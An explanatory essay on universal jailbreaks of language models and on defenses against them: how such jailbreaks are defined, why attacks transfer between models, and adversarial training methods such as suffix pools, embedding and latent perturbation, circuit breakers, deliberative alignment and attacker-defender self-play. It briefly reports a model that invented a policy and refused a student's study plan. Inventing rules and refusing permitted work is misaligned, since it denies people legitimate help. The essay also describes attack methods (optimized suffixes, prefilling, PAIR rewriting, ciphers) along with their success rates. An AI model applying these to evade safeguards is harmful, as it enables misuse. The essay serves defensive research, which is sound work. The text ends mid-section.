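# Adversarial training and system-level guardrails against universal jailbreaks of language models

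## Universal jailbreaks and the two kinds of defense

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a language model that gets past its safeguards and elicits an answer its developer wants it to withhold. Many jailbreaks work for only one or a few requests. A universal jailbreak works on most of the forbidden requests in a domain, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks, so an attacker can reuse it to get answers to many questions. Developers defend against universal jailbreaks in two ways. They can train the model on attacks so that it learns to refuse them (adversarial training), or they can add programs around the model that screen prompts, answers and the model's internal activity (system-level guardrails).

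A language model has to be trained to refuse requests. Its developer first trains it to assign probabilities to the next token, a word or piece of a word, in an enormous body of text, some of it harmful. In a second phase, post-training, the developer turns the model into an assistant by fine-tuning it on example conversations and then on comparisons between answers, which makes the preferred kind of answer more probable. This phase includes safety training, which uses examples of dangerous requests for which the preferred answer is a refusal.

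All this shifts probabilities without necessarily erasing what the model learned earlier. The results in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) are consistent with a conjecture that any training which weakens an unwanted behavior without removing it will leave some prompts that bring the behavior back. Attackers search for such prompts with many known jailbreak methods, including role-play, odd strings of characters added to the request, languages with little training data, and unusual encodings of the text.

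### What counts as universal

Let Q be the set of forbidden requests in a domain, and let T be a transformation that turns a plain request q into an attacking prompt T(q). A judge compares the model's answer with the original request and gives it a score between 0, for a refusal or an irrelevant reply, and 1, for a complete harmful answer. The score of T is then

S(T) = the share of requests q in Q for which the answer to T(q) scores at least τ

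and T is universal when S(T) reaches a threshold θ. Someone still has to choose the requests Q, the bar τ for a sufficiently harmful answer, and the threshold θ. Different groups have chosen quite differently.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the AI developer Anthropic on filters around a model, defines a universal jailbreak as a prompting approach that reliably bypasses safeguards on the "vast majority" of queries in a domain and obtains highly detailed harmful information. The researchers' test was stricter than this definition, since they gave outside attackers ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and looked for a technique that got the model to answer all ten. An answer counted if it contained at least half as much of the listed harmful content as a model without safety training typically supplied.

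*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), from the research organization FAR.AI, sets the threshold for a universal jailbreak at 75 percent of one domain's requests on one model, or 54 out of 72. An answer had to satisfy three automated graders, which assessed compliance, relevance to the request, and the share of expected harmful content. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) sets no numerical threshold. It defines a universal jailbreak as one that unblocks "an entire class of harmful behaviors", a narrow harmful jailbreak as one that unblocks a specific harmful behavior, and a minor jailbreak as one that reaches only requests that the filters block out of caution. Soon afterwards, Anthropic published a draft severity scale that dropped the sharp distinction and graded breadth by how many distinct targets, tasks or attack types one technique covers.

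Prize competitions tend to be the most demanding. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 for one prompt that gets the model to answer all five biosafety questions from a clean chat without triggering moderation. Its predecessor, the *GPT-5 bio bug bounty* (2025), required answers to all ten of its questions. In July 2026 OpenAI (2026) doubled the reward and made the program permanent.

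These differences can change whether a technique counts as universal. One that gets a model to answer four out of five questions is universal by FAR.AI's standard but wins no full prize from OpenAI. The number of questions also matters when a technique must succeed on all of them. If it has an independent 90 percent chance of success on each question, it will clear a list of five 59 percent of the time, but a list of ten only 35 percent of the time. A claim that nobody has found a universal jailbreak of a model therefore means little unless the reader knows the list of questions and the passing threshold.

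People openly dispute where to set τ, the bar for a harmful answer. In June 2026, the hacker known as Pliny the Liberator and Anthropic used different values of τ. Pliny posted screenshots of Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 giving what Pliny called useful information on cybersecurity, chemistry and explosives. Anthropic told SecurityWeek that the post showed no jailbreak of the model's safety systems, because a true jailbreak would have to bypass the core safeguards and give meaningful assistance.

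### Why breadth matters

Sharma and colleagues tie the danger to non-experts, who need a reliable technique because they cannot check scientific claims themselves. Non-experts also need help at many separate steps, none of which they can carry out with general knowledge alone.

In a simple model, a project has N steps and the attacker gets a detailed answer at each with probability p, independently. The chance of getting detailed answers at every step is p to the power N. Sharma and colleagues took p to be 60 percent, because their most successful participant had obtained fully detailed answers to six of the ten questions. The chance is then about 0.6 percent for ten steps and about 0.004 percent for twenty. If a universal jailbreak raised p to 95 percent, the chance for ten steps would be 60 percent.

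They offer this as an illustration, and it probably overstates the defender's advantage somewhat, because the steps are not equally hard. In their own test, attackers got past the defenses on the most resistant question in four reports and on the easiest in more than thirty. An attacker who lacks one step may also find it in a library or get it from another company's model. Still, it seems generally right that when harm requires many answers, missing a few sets the attacker back by far more than a proportional share of the project.

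The other reason is that universal jailbreaks can be reused. The survey *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) compares them to "master keys", which an attacker can apply repeatedly with little adaptation. The attacker can also share them with people who don't understand why they work. On Anthropic's draft scale, a technique therefore scores higher if it is already public or easy to obtain. Providers patch exact prompts that circulate widely, so Timm and colleagues reworded published attacks before testing them. In their experience, the underlying mechanism still works after a particular prompt stops working.

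### From image classifiers to chatbots

Researchers studied universal attacks on image classifiers before chatbots. They had known since about 2014 that a tiny change computed for a specific image could make a neural network mislabel it. In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) asked whether one fixed change could do this for nearly all images. Formally, they sought a vector v of size at most ξ such that, for a randomly drawn image x, the classifier labels x + v differently from x with probability at least 1 − δ. This has the same structure as the definition above, with "add v" in place of T and 1 − δ in place of θ.

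The researchers found such vectors for all six networks they tried. A barely visible pattern changed the label of between 78 and 94 percent of images that were not used to compute it. Patterns also worked across networks. One computed for VGG-19 fooled each of the other five on more than half of the images. They proposed that the boundaries between a network's categories run in related directions near different images, so a push that crosses one boundary tends to cross many. A random push drawn from those shared directions fooled the network on 38 percent of images, compared with 10 percent for a fully random push of equal size.

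Text was harder to attack because an attacker has to swap whole tokens rather than adjust them slightly. People mostly wrote jailbreaks by hand until 2023, when Zou and colleagues automated the work with a search that used the model's gradients, which measure how a small change in the input would alter the output. The search looked for a single suffix that could be added to any of 25 harmful requests to make the model likely to begin its reply by agreeing. On 100 other requests, the suffix succeeded 98 percent of the time against the open model Vicuna-7B and 84 percent against Llama-2-7B-Chat.

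Zou and colleagues then tried suffixes computed on open models against commercial chatbots, whose internals they could not see. Without any attack, GPT-3.5 complied with 1.8 percent of 388 harmful requests and GPT-4 with 8.0 percent. When they tried several suffixes in turn and counted the attack as successful if any of them worked, the rates rose to 86.6 percent for GPT-3.5 and 46.9 percent for GPT-4. By the same measure, the attack succeeded on 66.0 percent of requests to Google's PaLM-2 and 2.1 percent of requests to Anthropic's Claude 2.

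Those results made the paper famous, but they counted an attack as successful if any of several suffixes worked, a looser standard than "universal" suggests. The best single short suffix reached 47.4 percent on GPT-3.5 and 34.5 percent on GPT-4. Only a long suffix made by joining three others, which reached 79.6 percent on GPT-3.5, would pass a 75 percent threshold today, and the 2023 tests counted any reasonable attempt to comply as a success. Developers have long since replaced all of these models, but the finding that an outsider can prepare an attack on one model and use it on another has lasted.

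### Why attacks transfer

Zou and colleagues suspected that the suffixes did best against the GPT models because Vicuna, which was trained on ChatGPT's answers, resembled them. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) tested the role of similarity directly in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*. They ran 33 jailbreak strategies on 313 harmful requests against 20 open models and sampled ten answers to each prompt. They also measured how similar each pair of models was by checking how often the two models' internal representations placed the same harmless prompts close together. Strong jailbreaks transferred more predictably between similar models, and no highly similar pair showed weak transfer. Some dissimilar pairs also showed strong transfer, so similarity cannot fully explain transfer.

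They then created the similarity deliberately by training one model to imitate another's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions. Attacks developed on the imitator then worked better on the original. A hosted service could not have prevented this by refusing harmful requests, because the imitator's training used none of the target's answers to them. The experiments covered three pairs of open models, the largest with 27 billion parameters, and it is uncertain how far the effect extends to today's much larger commercial systems.

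*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) explains why some attacks hardly transfer between models. Suppose a model computes f(x) = w · φ(x), where φ(x) is its internal representation of the input x and w maps that representation to the output. A second model can compute the same function with its representations rotated by a matrix Q. Any change to the input affects both models identically, because they compute the same function. But adding the same vector δ to each model's internal representation shifts the first model's output by w · δ and the second's by w · (Qδ). For a random rotation in H dimensions, the ratio of the second shift to the first has mean zero and variance 1/H. At 4,096 dimensions, the transferred effect is typically between 1 and 2 percent of the original.

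Experiments on real models broadly agreed. Attacks that fed optimized vectors straight into one language model did almost nothing to others, while text suffixes sometimes carried over completely and sometimes failed. This account is compatible with that of Angell and colleagues, who trace transfer to similar representations. Their measure depends only on which prompts lie near one another, and rotation doesn't change that.

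Defenders can also use the transfer of jailbreaks between models. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026) investigates whether they can detect a jailbreak by checking if the prompt works on a small model before the large one responds.

### Defenses inside the model and around it

Training changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, so the defense is part of the model wherever it is deployed. A guardrail is a separate component of the service. An input classifier scores the prompt before the model answers, and an output classifier scores the answer, often while the model is still writing it. An activation probe is a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations. It counts as a guardrail because it doesn't change the model's trained behavior. Guardrails also include access controls and account monitoring, which can catch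 a pattern of misuse after individual exchanges have gone undetected. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* gives this as the company's reason for keeping that model's customer data for 30 days.

Developers can change one kind of defense without changing the other. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes one underlying model released in two forms, with additional safeguards on Fable 5.1 for general use.

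Research on image classifiers gave reasons to doubt both kinds of defense. When Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues retrained a network on its own universal perturbations, the rate at which newly computed perturbations fooled it fell from 93.7 to 76.2 percent, but after a second round of retraining it was 80.0 percent. According to Zou and colleagues, detectors placed in front of image classifiers had fared no better by 2023, because attackers targeted the detector and the classifier together. A hosted chatbot has one advantage over a network in a laboratory, because its operator controls how much the attacker sees.

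### The attacker and the measures

The attacker considered here is an outsider who uses a hosted model through a chat window or an API, the interface through which programs send it requests. The attacker writes the prompt and, through some APIs, can also set the system prompt and fabricate earlier turns of the conversation, but cannot see the weights, the gradients or the classifiers' scores. The attacker can learn from the model's answers and refusals, and can practice attacks on open models. This definition excludes insiders, people who steal model weights, and people who run a downloaded model themselves, since they can switch off any filter.

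Attack success rate is the share of either attempts or forbidden requests for which an attack obtains a harmful answer. The two versions can differ greatly because models choose their words partly at random. If a prompt works on one try in ten, an attacker who makes ten independent tries has a 65 percent chance of succeeding at least once. Angell and colleagues therefore report both the average score over ten answers, which they call a jailbreak's strength, and the highest of those scores, which they call its success.

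The false positive rate is the share of harmless requests that a safeguard blocks. It needs to be very low because nearly all requests are harmless. At a rate of one in a thousand, a service that receives ten million harmless requests a day would block ten thousand of them. When researchers use automated graders in their experiments, a false positive is instead a safe answer wrongly marked as a successful attack.

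A static attack is fixed in advance, while an adaptive attack is designed or adjusted to beat the particular defense it faces. The 2023 suffixes were adaptive against Vicuna, on which the search ran, and static against GPT-4. Static attacks are easy to run by the thousand, and FAR.AI's 2026 tests used only these, leaving out methods that search repeatedly against the live target. An adaptive attacker can also use static attacks, so a success rate measured with static attacks alone is at best a lower limit on what a determined person could achieve.

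## How adversarial training works on a language model

In adversarial training, the developer searches for prompts that defeat the current model, trains the model to refuse them, and then searches again, because the changed model will usually have different weak points. Safety training on a fixed list of dangerous requests prepares a model for the attacks on that list, but doesn't update them as the model changes. People also use "adversarial training" loosely for training on any collection of known jailbreaks.

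### The min-max objective

The standard formulation comes from work on image classifiers. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, described adversarial training as a search for the weights θ that solve

min over θ of E [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here x is an image, y is its correct label, and L is the loss, which grows as the network's answer gets worse. S is the set of changes the attacker may make, such as altering each pixel by at most a small amount. The inner maximum is the attack, which searches for the allowed change δ that makes the loss largest. The outer minimum is the training, which searches for weights that make this worst-case loss as small as possible on average over the data (the E).

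This objective guarantees that if the loss is small even at the worst δ, no change in S fools the network. The guarantee covers only changes in S, and it depends on finding the worst δ. Mądry and colleagues searched with projected gradient descent, which repeatedly moves the image in a direction that raises the loss and pulls it back whenever it leaves S. To check whether the search missed much, they restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of five images, and the losses it reached clustered tightly. Under the strongest attacks they tried, their best network for handwritten digits was right more than 89 percent of the time, and their network for small color photographs was right 46 percent of the time.

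A language model needs a somewhat different objective, because the attacker wants a particular harmful answer and not just any mistake. For each forbidden request q, the training data contain a refusal r and a harmful answer h, or at least its opening words. The attack δ is the allowed change to the prompt that makes h most probable. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, built a loss from three parts:

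toward loss = −log p(r | q + δ)

away loss = −log (1 − p(h | q + δ))

utility loss = −log p(a | u)

where p is the probability that the model assigns to an answer, u is an ordinary harmless request and a is a good answer to it. The toward loss falls as the refusal becomes more probable, and the away loss falls as the harmful answer becomes less probable. The utility loss preserves helpfulness. Without it, a model could minimize the other two by refusing everything.

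This is no longer strictly a single min-max problem, because the attacker maximizes the probability of h while the trainer minimizes a sum that includes other terms. The same logic applies, though, and the guarantee still covers only attacks in S. For images, S is at least a plausible description of what an attacker might do. But nobody knows how to write down the set of all prompts a person might use to manipulate a chatbot, so every method uses a narrower S, in the hope that the model will also resist attacks outside it.

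### One round of training

Each round begins with a batch of forbidden requests. The developer freezes the model's weights and searches for a change to each request that makes the model more likely to begin the harmful answer. The developer then runs the attacked prompts through the model and computes the toward and away losses.

Suppose, for simplicity, that a model under attack gives the refusal a probability of 0.1 and the harmful answer a probability of 0.6. The toward loss is then 2.3 and the away loss is 0.9. If training changes those probabilities to 0.9 and 0.01, the sum of the two losses drops from 3.2 to about 0.1.

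Next, the developer draws a batch of harmless conversations without attacks and computes the utility loss on them. The developer then adds the three losses together and uses the gradient of the sum to adjust every weight slightly to reduce it, treating the attacks just found as fixed. The old attacks may no longer work after the adjustment, and in the next round the developer searches for attacks against the new weights.

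### Why searching text is expensive

With images, the gradient shows how to adjust each pixel, and ten or twenty small steps usually find a damaging change. Text can only be changed by swapping whole tokens, and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10^90 possible twenty-token suffixes.

The 2023 suffix search, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), deals with this by using gradients to shortlist promising swaps. It then runs the model on the candidates to see which one actually helps, and repeats the process for the next swap. Mazeika and colleagues put the time for one finished attack on a seven-billion-parameter model at 20 minutes on an A100, a data-center chip. A training run needs thousands of attacks, and each becomes less effective as the model's weights change.

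In 2023, Jain and colleagues avoided the computation needed to search for new attacks during training by using a fixed set of attacks, but their results were negative. Much of the research since then has tried to reduce that computation enough to keep the search inside the training loop. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) still has this aim.

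### A maintained pool of suffixes

Mazeika and colleagues reduce the computation adversarial training needs by reusing old attacks. Their method, Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense (R2D2), keeps a pool of 180 prompts with optimized suffixes. In each round, it picks eight at random, improves their suffixes with five steps of the suffix search against the current weights, and trains the model on the result. The improved suffixes go back into the pool, so the next search starts from an attack that was recently effective. Every 50 rounds, it resets a fifth of the pool to keep the attacks varied.

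A run of 500 rounds took 16 hours on eight A100s, or 128 chip-hours. Those rounds used 4,000 attacks, and computing them all from scratch would have taken about 1,300 chip-hours for the search alone.

They applied R2D2 to Mistral 7B, an open model, and tested it with *HarmBench*, their collection of 510 harmful behaviors and 18 attack methods. The suffix search succeeded on 5.9 percent of requests, compared with 31.8 percent for Llama 2 7B Chat, which had been one of the hardest open models to attack. R2D2 also did best against two variants of the search, one that optimizes a single suffix for many requests and one that transfers suffixes from other models. These variants most resemble the universal suffixes of 2023.

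Mazeika and colleagues used the set of suffixes as S, and protection was weaker against attacks that look nothing like suffixes. One example is PAIR, in which a second language model keeps rewriting the request in readable English after seeing the target's replies. They concluded that training may need to include several diverse attacks.

R2D2 also made the model refuse too much. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, found that the model refused requests phrased as commands, even a request for a story, but answered the same requests phrased as polite questions, even the harmful ones. The training data consisted mostly of commands, and the model had apparently learned to refuse based on grammar as well as harmfulness. Standard knowledge benchmarks didn't reveal this because they leave out chat formatting, and the excess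 refusals appeared mainly when that formatting was present.

### Perturbing word embeddings

Xhonneux and colleagues avoided the search over tokens by changing their embeddings instead. A language model first looks up each token's embedding, a list of numbers that represents the token in all later computation and can be changed by small amounts. The attack adds a vector δᵢ, of length at most ε, to the embedding of each token i in the request. Ten gradient steps are enough to find vectors that make the harmful answer likely. The researchers set ε to between 5 and 10 percent of the average length of an embedding. The perturbed prompt generally doesn't correspond to any text that someone could type.

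One of their two versions, CAT, uses toward, away and utility losses similar to those of R2D2, except that its away loss is log p(h). Because log p(h) has no lower bound as p(h) approaches zero, they added a cutoff below which decreasing it further barely reduces the loss. They also tried R2D2's away loss, which levels off without a cutoff, but could not get a model that was both robust and useful.

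The second version, CAPO, needs no harmless data. It compares the trained model with a frozen copy of the original and computes

m = log [ p(r | q + δ) / p₀(r | q) ] − log [ p(h | q + δ) / p₀(h | q) ]

where p₀ comes from the frozen copy, which sees the request without the attack. The loss is (m − 1/(2β))², so training aims for a fixed margin between refusal and harmful answer and then stops. Because the original model anchors the comparison, the trained model has less opportunity to drift into refusing everything.

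The savings are very large. A forward pass runs the model once, and a backward pass computes gradients.

| | R2D2 | CAT | CAPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes to compute one attack | 2,570 | 20 | 20 |
| Passes in the whole training run | 165,632,000 | 234,000 | 552,960 |
| Seconds per weight update, one A100 | 1,567.8 | 3.2 | 3.2 |

One attack therefore takes about 128 times less computation. Over the whole run, CAPO used about 300 times fewer passes than R2D2, and CAT used about 700 times fewer. The whole-run totals are rough because they assume 2,000 training iterations for R2D2, while Mazeika and colleagues report 500.

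On small models, resistance to impossible prompts largely carried over to real ones. For Zephyr 7B, a chat model built on Mistral 7B, PAIR succeeded 10 percent of the time after CAT, compared with 40 percent after R2D2. Phi-3-Mini trained with CAPO withstood every attempt by the suffix search, by PAIR and by AutoDAN, which evolves readable jailbreaks with a genetic algorithm. Under CAT, however, PAIR still often succeeded against both Phi-3-Mini and Mistral 7B. When the researchers repeated the CAPO training of another model, Gemma, without the perturbations, it gained no robustness, so the perturbations were responsible for the gains.

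The tests used only 40 harmful requests. With no successes in 40 independent tries, the true success rate could still be as high as 7 percent. A larger ε also made the model more robust but less capable in general, and at the extreme it resisted attacks but was useless. Xhonneux and colleagues didn't have the computing power to test models of 70 billion parameters or more.

Later work tries to explain why the resistance carries over. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) analyzes a simplified transformer and derives a bound on its error under attacks on the input. The bound shrinks as the embedding perturbations used in training grow larger. Based on this analysis, the researchers added a regularizing term to the loss and tested it on six real models against six common jailbreaks. According to *Information Theoretic Adversarial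 Training of Large Language Models* (2026), Fu and colleagues found in 2025, in both theory and experiments, that training on suffixes of a given length protects against suffixes whose length grows with the square of the training length. If that holds generally, developers can train on short attacks, which take less compute. The result doesn't cover jailbreaks that work without suffixes, such as role-play or repeated rewriting of the request.

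*MixAT* (2025) addresses that gap by adding some attacks on the actual text to the embedding perturbations used in training. Its running time is comparable to that of CAT and CAPO.

### Perturbing hidden activations

Embeddings are the first of many internal representations. A model passes its input through dozens of layers, and each produces activations, lists of numbers that describe the text more and more abstractly. Latent adversarial training adds a perturbation δ to these activations. If the model is g(f(x)), where f covers the layers up to some point and g covers the rest, ordinary adversarial training computes g(f(x + δ)), and the latent version computes g(f(x) + δ).

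Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, argued that latent adversarial training should help against attacks that nobody has thought of. The one strange prompt that triggers a harmful process may be impossible to find, but if the process has a recognizable form in the middle of the network, perturbing the activations there can trigger it without that prompt. The perturbation stands in for unknown prompts that might have a similar effect, and they did not assume that real attackers can reach the activations.

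Their attacks were untargeted, meaning they only pushed the model away from the right answer. Their evaluation compared the trade-off between accuracy on ordinary inputs and accuracy under 18 kinds of attack not used in training. On an image classifier, the latent method improved this trade-off 68 percent more than ordinary adversarial training did. On a text classifier facing attacks written by people, the advantage was only 1.1 percent. Robustness training can evidently also make untested failures worse, since they found settings in which either kind of training made a language model more sensitive to a hidden trigger planted in it earlier.

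Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, made the attack targeted. Their perturbation minimizes

−log p(h) − log (1 − p(r))

which makes the harmful answer more probable and the refusal less so. The weights then minimize the same expression with r and h swapped, plus a loss that keeps the model's behavior on harmless prompts close to the original. They perturbed four layers at once, spaced through the network, and only at the positions of the prompt. Untargeted attacks did about as well in most of their tests, but much worse against optimized suffixes and prefilling, in which the attacker writes the first words of the model's answer and lets it continue.

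On Llama-3-8B, the success rate of prefilling fell from 48.8 to 6.8 percent, and that of optimized suffixes fell from 19.7 to 0.9 percent. Much of that drop came from refusal training with toward and away losses but no attacks, which by itself lowered the rates to 13.5 and 3.9 percent. PAIR's success rate rose from 8.9 to 14.3 percent after refusal training alone, but was 3.3 percent when the training also included embedding and latent attacks. The model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 63.8 to 61.3 percent.

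All those rates depend heavily on the automated grader. PAIR's success rate against the original Llama-3-8B was 8.9 percent with the grader used for these figures and 54.0 percent with the grader from *HarmBench*. The ranking of the defenses stayed roughly the same. Sheshadri and colleagues also managed to jailbreak their own model by hand, though they found it relatively difficult.

Their method needed over 700 times fewer passes than R2D2 but only about 36 times fewer chip-hours, because a chip can try many candidate suffixes at the same time. A developer's savings in money would therefore probably be closer to 36-fold.

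### Circuit breakers

*Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that trains the model without searching for attacks. It is based on the observation that attacks vary far more than the harmful answers they aim to produce. If a model represents writing a harmful answer in a characteristic way, whatever the prompt, training can target that representation directly.

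The training data have two parts. One consists of harmful answers, and the other of things the model should go on doing, such as ordinary conversation and proper refusals. For models that already refuse well, the researchers deleted the harmful requests and kept only the answers, because with the request in place the model would be representing a refusal. Let v be the original model's internal representation of a text and v′ that of the model in training. On harmful text the rerouting loss is

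max(0, cos(v, v′))

where cos is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. It is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. Training therefore turns the new representation away from the old one until the two have nothing in common, and then stops. On all other text the retain loss is the distance between v and v′, which keeps the representation where it was. Training begins with all the weight on rerouting and gradually shifts it until the two losses count equally. When an attack then gets the model to begin a harmful answer, the representations it would need to continue are no longer there, and the text breaks off into a refusal or into nonsense.

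The researchers tested two open models, with R2D2 for comparison, on requests from *HarmBench*. The table gives attack success rates in percent.

| Attack | Mistral 7B | R2D2 | Mistral 7B with circuit breakers | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-8B with circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain request) | 57.8 | 16.5 | 4.9 | 12.4 | 1.2 |
| Optimized suffix | 88.7 | 7.8 | 11.2 | 44.5 | 2.5 |
| Rewriting by another model (PAIR) | 69.5 | 59.9 | 23.3 | 18.7 | 7.5 |
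| Other languages | 34.1 | 4.7 | 7.3 | 19.3 | 3.5 |
| Prefilling | 95.0 | 46.9 | 4.9 | 84.9 | 3.3 |
| Perturbed embeddings | 92.1 | 46.3 | 15.7 | 80.4 | 9.6 |
| Average of all ten tests | 76.7 | 31.7 | 9.8 | 38.1 | 3.8 |

R2D2 defends better than circuit breakers against optimized suffixes, the attack it was trained on, but much worse against PAIR and prefilling. This result would be expected if adversarial training protects mainly against the chosen S and attacks close to it.

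Prefilling matters most for universal jailbreaks because an attacker can apply the same technique to every request, so its success rate is roughly the share of requests it gets a model to answer. That rate is 95.0 percent on Mistral 7B and 84.9 percent on Llama-3-8B, which would pass a 75 percent threshold for a universal jailbreak, at least with this grader. Circuit breakers reduce it to below 5 percent on both models.

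Mistral's general ability barely changed. Its score on MT-Bench, a ten-point test of conversation, went from 7.60 to 7.53, while R2D2 scored 6.00. Adversarial training probably doesn't explain that whole gap, since R2D2 started from a base model with less post-training. Mazeika and colleagues measured 6.5 for the same version of Mistral, so R2D2 appears to have lost either 0.5 or 1.6 points, depending on which Mistral score one uses.

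Circuit breakers had the best published results of 2024 among methods that change the weights, although attackers later bypassed them by adapting their attacks. The table includes strong attacks, but the researchers ran existing methods and did not design any to exploit how rerouting works.

### Teaching a model its rules

All these methods train a model on examples or on internal states, and leave it to infer what the developer wants to forbid. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (December 2024) describes a different approach for the company's o-series reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. OpenAI taught these models the text of its safety policies and how to apply it.

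The process starts with a reasoning model trained to be helpful, with no safety data. OpenAI puts the relevant policy into the model's instructions, gives it a prompt that raises a safety question, and records its reasoning and answer. A second model, which can also read the policy, grades these examples and filters out the poor ones. OpenAI then deletes the policy from the instructions and fine-tunes the model on the remaining examples, so that it has to recall the rules without seeing them. OpenAI next trains the model with reinforcement learning, and the grading model can again read the policy. People write none of the reasoning or the answers. Older methods, including reinforcement learning from human feedback, used the written policy only to help label examples and never showed it to the model being trained.

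The hope behind deliberative alignment is that a model which can work out what a user is really asking for will recognize harmful requests in disguises it has never met. The method has no inner maximum and no set S. In OpenAI's example, a request was written in a simple letter-substitution cipher and surrounded by instructions meant to keep the model from spelling it out. In its reasoning, o1 decoded the message, identified the trick, went through the policy and refused. Training against suffixes gives a model no particular reason to resist a cipher. But adversarial training at least looks for the model's current weak points, which deliberative alignment as described does not do. Deliberative alignment also adds computation to every answer, because the model has to reason each time.

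OpenAI's system card for o1 (2024) compares the model with GPT-4o, which answers without such reasoning. On a set of difficult disallowed requests, o1 gave safe answers 92 percent of the time, compared with 71.3 percent for GPT-4o. On XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, o1 answered 94 percent and GPT-4o answered 92.4 percent. Improving both at once is unusual, since a model can nearly always become safer by refusing more. OpenAI also reported large gains on four sets of jailbreaks, taken from real ChatGPT traffic, public collections, human red-teamers and the academic benchmark StrongREJECT. For StrongREJECT, OpenAI scored the model on each prompt against the most effective tenth of the jailbreak techniques.

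These results are for known jailbreaks chosen in advance. o1 also differed from GPT-4o in much more than its safety training, so comparing the two cannot show how much of the gain came from reasoning about policy. Reasoning also introduced a new kind of error, in which the model invents a policy and withholds information because of it. OpenAI found this error in 0.09 percent of the roughly 100,000 responses it checked. In one case, the model refused to help a student write a study plan for a university application because it decided this would be a form of cheating.

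*STAR-1* (2025) adapts the idea to open models. It pairs requests with written policies for eight categories of harm, about 41,000 combinations in all, and selects about 1,000 examples of reasoning to train on. This is a small dataset, whereas adversarial training runs dozens of attack steps on every request.

### Self-play between attacker and defender

Some recent methods return to the min-max idea but replace the mechanical search with a language model that learns to attack. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes Self-RedTeam, a method in which one model plays both attacker and defender. The attacker rewrites a plain request to make a harmful one look innocent or a harmless one look suspicious, and the defender responds to the result. Neither role sees the other's reasoning.

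Classifiers then judge whether the prompt was harmful, whether the answer was harmful, and whether it was a refusal. The defender gains points for avoiding harmful answers, refusing harmful prompts and answering harmless ones, and the attacker gets the opposite score. The attacker also earns a bonus for keeping a harmful request harmful and a harmless one harmless. Including harmless requests stops the defender from winning by refusing everything.

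Liu and colleagues prove that in a simplified version of the game, every prompt gets a safe answer at equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing only its own strategy. In this version, a judge scores each answer between −1 and 1, with negative scores for unsafe answers and exactly 0 for a bare refusal. The defender can always secure 0 by refusing everything, so the average score at equilibrium must be at least 0. If some prompt drew a negative score, the attacker would do better by switching to it, which contradicts the equilibrium.

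The argument is valid, but "safe" here means safe according to the judge, which is itself a model that can make mistakes. The argument also assumes that the attacker can find any possible prompt and that training reaches an equilibrium, which real training does only approximately, if at all. The theorem is therefore a reason to train the attacker and the defender together, but it doesn't guarantee that any finished model is safe.

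The experiments covered five Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, and 14 safety benchmarks that included conversations of several turns. In the best case, the method cut the success rate of attacks by 95 percent on models that had already had ordinary safety training. Training against a changing defender also made the attackers' output 17.8 percent more diverse in meaning than training against a fixed one, where attackers tended to settle on a few themes such as disinformation campaigns. This diversity matters because a narrow S was the main weakness of R2D2.

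Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, object to two features of this design. The first is using one set of weights for both roles, since a model that can write harmful attacks when prompted to is unsafe as a defender. The second is giving the attacker the exact opposite of the defender's score. The attacker can then win by confusing the defender into producing gibberish, which is neither a good refusal nor a helpful answer, and the defender learns little from such games.

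AdvGame trains two separate models, an attacker and a defender. The attacker earns a reward when the defender complies with a harmful request or refuses a harmless one, so it has to make the defender mistake one kind of request for the other. A judge compares answers in pairs because language models are more reliable at comparing two answers than at scoring one. The judge also disqualifies any attack that changes the meaning of the original request. The defender learns to respond to harmful requests with safe information on a related subject, which is more useful than a flat refusal.

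Paulus and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B this way and tested them on *HarmBench* and against strong adaptive attacks. They report better robustness than earlier defended models, with general ability preserved or slightly improved on Qwen. For Llama, the attacker had to be a version with its refusals removed, because the standard version refused to write attacks. Developers can also use the trained attacker to find weaknesses in other models.

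I find the case for separate models convincing in principle, but the evidence on both sides comes from small models. An attacker model with eight billion parameters is a weak substitute for a determined person with months to spend. Both methods also keep the attacker's text close to readable language. Paulus and colleagues rely on a guardrail that flags improbable text to catch optimized suffixes, but Zou and colleagues had noted in 2024 that such filters work only against attackers who do not adapt to them.

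## Why adversarial training does not cover universal attacks

How well adversarial training protects against universal jailbreaks depends on how far a model's resistance generalizes beyond the attacks found during training. Gaps in the search for attacks hardly matter if a few thousand examples are enough for the model to learn to recognize a harmful request in any form. But if the model mostly learns to recognize the particular forms in those examples, an attacker needs to find only one form that training did not cover.

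### More combinations than a training run can reach

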